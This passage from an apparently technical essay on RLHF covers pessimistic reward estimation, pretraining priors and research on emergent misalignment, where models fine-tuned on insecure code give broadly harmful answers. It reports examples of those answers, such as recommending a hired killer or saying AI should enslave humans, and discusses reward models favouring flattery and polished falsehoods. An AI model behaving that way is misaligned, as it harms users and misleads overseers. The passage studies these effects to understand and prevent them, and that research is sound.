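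The pessimistic method gives a quantitative test of informativity. It finds the highest level of performance that a single policy can reach under every reward function in the set. If that level is above what the developer considers acceptable, the data are informative for acceptable behaviour, and the method has also found a policy that reaches that level.

Later work keeps the basic result and clarifies its conditions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) measures coverage by the average of 1/π₀ over the answers a policy gives, so a policy that always gives the best answer has a figure of 1,000 if the reference policy gives that answer once in a thousand times. In its bounds, the pessimistic policy needs good coverage only of the best policy, while the policy based on unadjusted estimates needs good coverage of every policy under consideration. Nika and colleagues build confidence sets that allow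 for tampered labels. They describe the worst-case calculation as the main difficulty, because it requires searching all candidate rewards. They report that, for a single agent, an early method's error grew with the fourth root of the tampered share, and only a later method recovered the square-root rate.

Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly usable when the reward is a neural network. They suggest the penalty for moving away from the reference policy as a practical substitute, since it also keeps the policy in the region the data cover. That fits the earlier result of Wu and colleagues, who needed no pessimistic estimates on top of this penalty. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) offers another substitute, a training penalty that is equivalent to pessimism over a confidence set if the reward is linear. Ensembles of reward models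 are a rougher substitute, but all their members can share an error.

### The price of pessimism

A pessimistic policy never gives answers whose value is too uncertain. If D in the table is really worth 5, users still get A, which is worth 4 points less, and nobody finds out because the policy never gives D. It would likewise keep giving the grieving user the familiar secular advice. Kim and colleagues derive a worst-case loss from poor coverage that applies to every method restricted to comparisons of the reference policy's answers, so no cleverer use of the same labels avoids this problem in general.

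The degree of caution depends on what "worst" means. Suppose answer A is worth 1 for certain, and answer B is worth either 0.9 or 10. Maximising the lowest reward selects A, but minimising the largest possible regret selects B, because B can fall short of A by only 0.1, while A can fall short of B by 9. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* gives an example of this disagreement. One must also choose whether to be pessimistic about each estimated value or about the policy as a whole. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) favours the second, which gives up a negligible amount in one possible world to avoid a large loss in another.

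A more serious problem is that the chain of inequalities depends on the true reward being in the set. When labellers systematically prefer polished falsehoods, the set narrows around a reward function that favours them, and more labels narrow it further. Even the worst case in that set then rates those falsehoods too highly. Latham and Moharrami add that the usual confidence bound does not automatically apply to a neural reward model that learns its features along with its weights. Pessimism is therefore a sound principle, but for present language models there is no reliable confidence set to apply it to.

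### If pretraining leaves only a few characters

On an optimistic view, pretraining has already narrowed the large model class assumed so far to a small one. Text on the internet comes from people whose traits go together. Someone who is careful with facts in one field, or dishonest in it, tends to be the same in others. A model that has learned to predict this text may therefore have learned a limited number of characters, and feedback would only have to select one.

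The three-feature example, where the comparisons could not separate accuracy from length, shows how much this could help. Suppose pretraining leaves just two candidates: an adviser with weights (1, 0, 0), who cares only about accuracy, and a flatterer with weights (0, 1, 1), who likes long answers and agreement. The developer compares answers that differ only in agreement. Under the adviser's weights, the expected split is 50:50, while under the flatterer's, the agreeable answer wins 73% of the time. About 45 such comparisons tell the two candidates apart with a 5% risk of error either way. This also determines the weights on accuracy and length, although no pair in the dataset separates those two features.

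In general, if pretraining restricts the weights to

θ = θ₀ + Uc

where U has k columns and c is a list of k unknown numbers, the rank condition applies to Uᵀz instead of z. Comparisons then only have to vary in k directions. With k = 4, as few as four kinds of comparison can be rich enough, even in a model with 12,288 features.

Evidence on whether k is small in real models comes from *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), which looked for such directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Nadaf fed the same reply through the model twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. Any difference in the model's internal activity therefore came from the description. He did this for four unrelated subjects, including code and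 sports, and kept the four main directions of difference for each, out of 5,120. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1, where random ones would overlap by 0.0008. When he added them to the activity of the otherwise unchanged model, it gave harmful answers up to 45.4% of the time.

So this model seems to represent "reckless or cautious" in much the same way whatever the subject, which partly supports the optimistic view. But the directions for formal and casual style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so sharing across subjects is not special to character. We also can't infer from one shared contrast how many other contrasts there are.

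OpenAI's training on traits such as honesty is the best behavioural evidence that models can generalise broadly from little data. But they can also generalise broadly from bad data.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on 6,000 programming tasks. Every reply in the training data was code with a security hole and no comment. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected, but it also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user take expired medicines, recommended a hired killer for an unhappy marriage and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the trained model's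 answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original model. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

The training data were demonstrations rather than comparisons, but they also left some behaviour undetermined. All 6,000 examples fit both "write insecure code and otherwise behave as before" and "be malicious", and none of them concerned marriage.

In control experiments, this effect did not appear after training on secure code, on compliance with harmful requests, or on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind the replies matters as well as their content. The effect also appeared in a model that had only been pretrained, so later safety training cannot be the whole cause.

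The measured size of the effect depends heavily on the test. Nadaf notes that GPT-4o's rate was 6% on a broader set of 48 questions, instead of 20%. Betley and colleagues also trained models to continue number sequences that often contained numbers such as 666 and 911. These models misbehaved most when the test question had the same format as the training data, so testing them only with ordinary questions could have missed most of the problem.

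This fits the optimistic view, because if a model has few characters to choose from, narrow training has to change all its behaviour. But it also means that a few thousand examples with an unintended common feature can select the wrong character as easily as good examples select the right one. In the example with the adviser and the flatterer, if users had liked agreeable answers for some harmless reason, their feedback would also have taught the model to prefer long ones.

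### Why training spreads the change

Many of the explanations concern the optimiser. A toy calculation shows how it can prefer a general change to a narrow one. Suppose that training on bad medical advice can adjust two numbers: g, which makes all answers more reckless, and c, which affects only medical ones. The training data require

g + c = 1

and leave open how to divide the change. Gradient descent from zero ends at g = c = ½, so half of the recklessness spreads to every other subject. As in the regression with x₁ = x₂, the even split comes from the fitting method.

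If pretraining has left a strong general direction, so that each unit of g has three times the effect, the condition becomes 3g + c = 1, and gradient descent ends at g = 0.3 and c = 0.1. Nine tenths of the change is then general, and only one tenth is confined to medicine. Adding ordinary requests with ordinary answers to the training data would force g to zero.

Real models show something similar. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* finds that models can learn the narrow task alone, but that the general solution is more stable and more efficient. A research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, obtains the narrow solution by adding a KL penalty that preserves behaviour in other subjects. The resulting models gave bad medical advice but answered general questions normally. The pull towards the reference policy therefore works if developers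 apply it outside the subject they are training on. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to the learning schedule instead of adding a penalty, and found no run that fitted the narrow data as well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

Nadaf distinguishes two accounts of the effect. In the first, the model treats bad advice as evidence about the speaker's character, which then affects every answer. In the second, the breadth is a by-product of optimisation, because some directions that help with the narrow task also govern unrelated behaviour. Removing his four-subject directions from the model's activity throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing random directions changed nothing, so the effect needs those directions. However, the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour, so the experiment does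 not show that a model can learn it without becoming broadly misaligned.

His results also weaken the evidence about intent. The first training step on insecure code pushed his model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the same code presented as educational. But after training, the models given insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8–5.2% of the time and those given educational code 4.5–8.0% of the time, the reverse of the order in GPT-4o.

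### How robust is the effect?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, ran the largest controlled comparison so far, with eight open models and 13 training datasets. Instead of one rate they measured eight behaviours, including deception, flattery and discrimination, on 3,202 test items, and left out items on the subject of the training data. For each behaviour they report

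(rate after training − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

which is 0 for no change and 1 for the worst possible result. The average was 0.233 for harmful datasets and −0.023 for harmless versions that, with one exception, used the same prompts. So the content of the replies caused the change, and not fine-tuning as such.

The models' scores ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, but they also barely picked up the behaviour they had been trained on. For instance, when trained to state falsehoods, Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.000 on falsehoods about other subjects, against 0.930 for the older Qwen3-32B. This check is coarse, with only 23 questions. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their training method, which adds small adjustable matrices to parts of the network, hardly reaches the layers that matter in Qwen3.8-27B's unusual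 architecture. If so, its low score is weak evidence about the character pretraining gave the model.

The benchmark also suggests that models' characters vary in more ways than from good to evil. If that were the only difference, one overall rate would predict all eight behaviours, but the rate on Betley and colleagues' eight questions leaves 40.5% of the variation unexplained. Of the pairs of trained models with identical rates, 68% differ by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. Training on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on those questions across the eight models, yet it raised discrimination by 0.18. The behaviours share a strong common factor. A few comparisons might determine that factor, but they would not determine the remaining variation.

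Good data can reverse the misalignment, though perhaps less easily than people first thought. Betley and colleagues summarise work in which further training on a small number of harmless examples notably reduced misalignment, even when the examples came from a different narrow subject. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) likewise reports that models recovered almost at once after a few aligned examples, but the speed was largely due to the length of the replies in the two datasets. With lengths matched, the models could be moved repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. Because the models' character changes this readily in either direction, these results are weak evidence that pretraining holds behaviour in place.

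### When is a prior good enough to rely on?

In statistics, a prior is what one assumes before seeing the data. Bayes' rule shows why the question matters most in open regions:

odds after the data = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio compares how well two candidates predict the labels. If an intent-follower and an approval-seeker predict the same labels, the ratio is 1, and even a million comparisons leave the prior odds from pretraining unchanged. Good results on the feedback data therefore cannot show that the prior is good, and evidence for that has to come from somewhere else.

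If researchers understood what pretraining leaves open, they could predict how a given dataset will change behaviour on questions it does not mention. Their record so far is poor. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that experts failed to predict emergent misalignment in a survey registered before the results were known. Measurements inside the model have given better predictions. Zhang, Weckauff and their co-authors predicted alignment scores on individual questions from the model's internal activity before the narrow training. Nadaf's first-step measurements correlated at 0.77–0.80 with later movement towards misaligned answers, though much of this correlation reflected which questions were easy to move in any direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) similarly examines whether the generalisation is still surprising when the data are compared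 as the base model represents them.

Test questions have to be far enough from the training data to test generalisation. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* separates levels of generalisation. Domingues and colleagues require both the question and the harmful content to lie outside the training subject, so more bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice does not count. The same standard should apply to good behaviour. If a model learns honesty from conversations about history, its honesty about geography is only weak evidence that the honesty generalises. Honesty while using tools, under pressure and with no grader apparently present, would be stronger evidence.

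Agreement between separately pretrained models would also be evidence of a tight prior. If pretraining reliably left the same few characters, models pretrained from different random seeds should make the same choices after the same feedback. Eisenstein and colleagues found frequent disagreements between such reward models, which does not suggest a tight prior, though the models were small.

Even if no pretraining run produced a bad character, researchers would need 29 independent runs to rule out, with 95% confidence, that one run in ten does. Nobody will pretrain 29 leading models for a test. Researchers could use small models, but it is unclear how well the results would apply to large ones. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment nearly absent in weaker models and strongest in GPT-4.1, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size.
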